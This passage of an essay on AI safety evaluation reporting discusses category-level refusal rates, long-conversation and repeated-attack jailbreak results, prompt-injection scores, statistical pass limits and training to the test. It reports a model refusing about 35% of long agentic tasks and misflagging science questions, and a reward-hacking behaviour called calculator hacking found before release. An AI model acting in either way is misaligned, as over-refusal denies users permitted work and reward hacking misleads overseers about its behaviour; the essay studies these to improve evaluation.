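| Harmful requests | One rate for 16 areas, with separate tables for child safety and self-harm | Rates by category on difficult conversations |
| Harmless requests | One rate for 16 areas, with separate tables for child safety and self-harm | A pooled chart of safety against helpfulness |
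| Long or repeated attempts | Rates by area for long conversations | Worst-case success by number of attacks |

The missing breakdown by area matters more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Without added instructions, Fable 5.1 refused 0% of the harmless requests, so no area can have hidden over-refusal on that test. For harmful requests, Anthropic named disordered eating and targeted violence as smaller causes of the decline since Claude Opus 5, alongside illegal substances, but a reader can't tell how large the decline was in each area.

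The breakdown of long conversations is more informative. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's results as comparable to Mythos 5's, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. On child safety, the model gave harmless responses to 99.90% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of long conversations. The second figure rose to 100% with the instructions in Anthropic's own app. Each area has its own grading rules for long conversations, so it makes sense to compare versions within an area but not across areas.

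OpenAI reports that Astra is both safer and more helpful than earlier models, which it calls a Pareto improvement. The claim is based on two pooled scores, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement in every category. On requests that combine text and images, the score for hate fell, although OpenAI found the drop wasn't statistically significant.

In OpenAI's test with repeated attacks, a model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help on all n attempts, which can distinguish models that have the same average. If every prompt has a 1% chance of failure, the success rate falls from 99% on one attempt to 37% over 100. If 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, the rate stays at 99%. For malicious instructions hidden in outside content, OpenAI instead reports an average over queries, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The remaining 0.21% could be isolated failures or one attack that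 works every time.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but whether 91.5% is enough depends on how severe the other 8.5% are and how many of them the filters around the model would stop.

### False alarms and cost

Strict limits can reject good models. Suppose the limit is 1% and a model's true failure rate is 0.5%. On 299 prompts, it passes only if it has no failures, which happens 22% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, it can have up to 12 failures, and it passes about 79% of the time. If it had to pass ten independent tests of this size, its chance of passing all of them would be about 9%.

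Repeating the test until the model passes would make a wrong pass more likely. A category exactly at its limit has up to a 5% chance of passing one test, but up to a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. The developer could plan for a second test in advance, using new prompts and a stricter confidence level.

Checking a limit of 0.1% separately for each combination of 16 areas and seven languages would take at least 335,440 responses, even if none of them failed, and all of them would need grading. It seems more reasonable to reserve such strict limits for the few categories where a single failure could do serious damage, and to accept wider margins of error for less serious failures such as rude language.

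### Over-refusal and training to the test

Refusals of harmless requests need limits too. Otherwise T, the model that refuses everything, would pass. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes what cautious safeguards can do without such limits. Evaluators reported that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology, and switched to an older model partway through.

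Developers can sometimes fix this without giving up the safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced switches to a less capable model on biology questions by about 85% in the company's testing. After loosening a filter, a developer should rerun the harmful test prompts in the same category, because a drop in false alarms doesn't show whether the filter still catches harmful requests.

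The hardest problem to fix may be that developers will train their models to pass the listed categories. It helps to use new prompts for every release and to keep them from the people who train the model. For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that hadn't supplied any training data. Those prompts test whether the model can handle new attacks, but only on subjects that OpenAI already covers.

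Replaying real conversations can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to list. According to *The Core Methodology*, OpenAI's simulation found a form of reward hacking before release, called calculator hacking, that narrower tests had missed. A developer can then add such behaviour to the score matrix and set a limit for it before testing the next version.

The developer could publish the matrix without the prompts by listing each result under an anonymous label and letting outside testers check the prompts privately. Any published prompt could end up in training data, and the most dangerous ones would help attackers.
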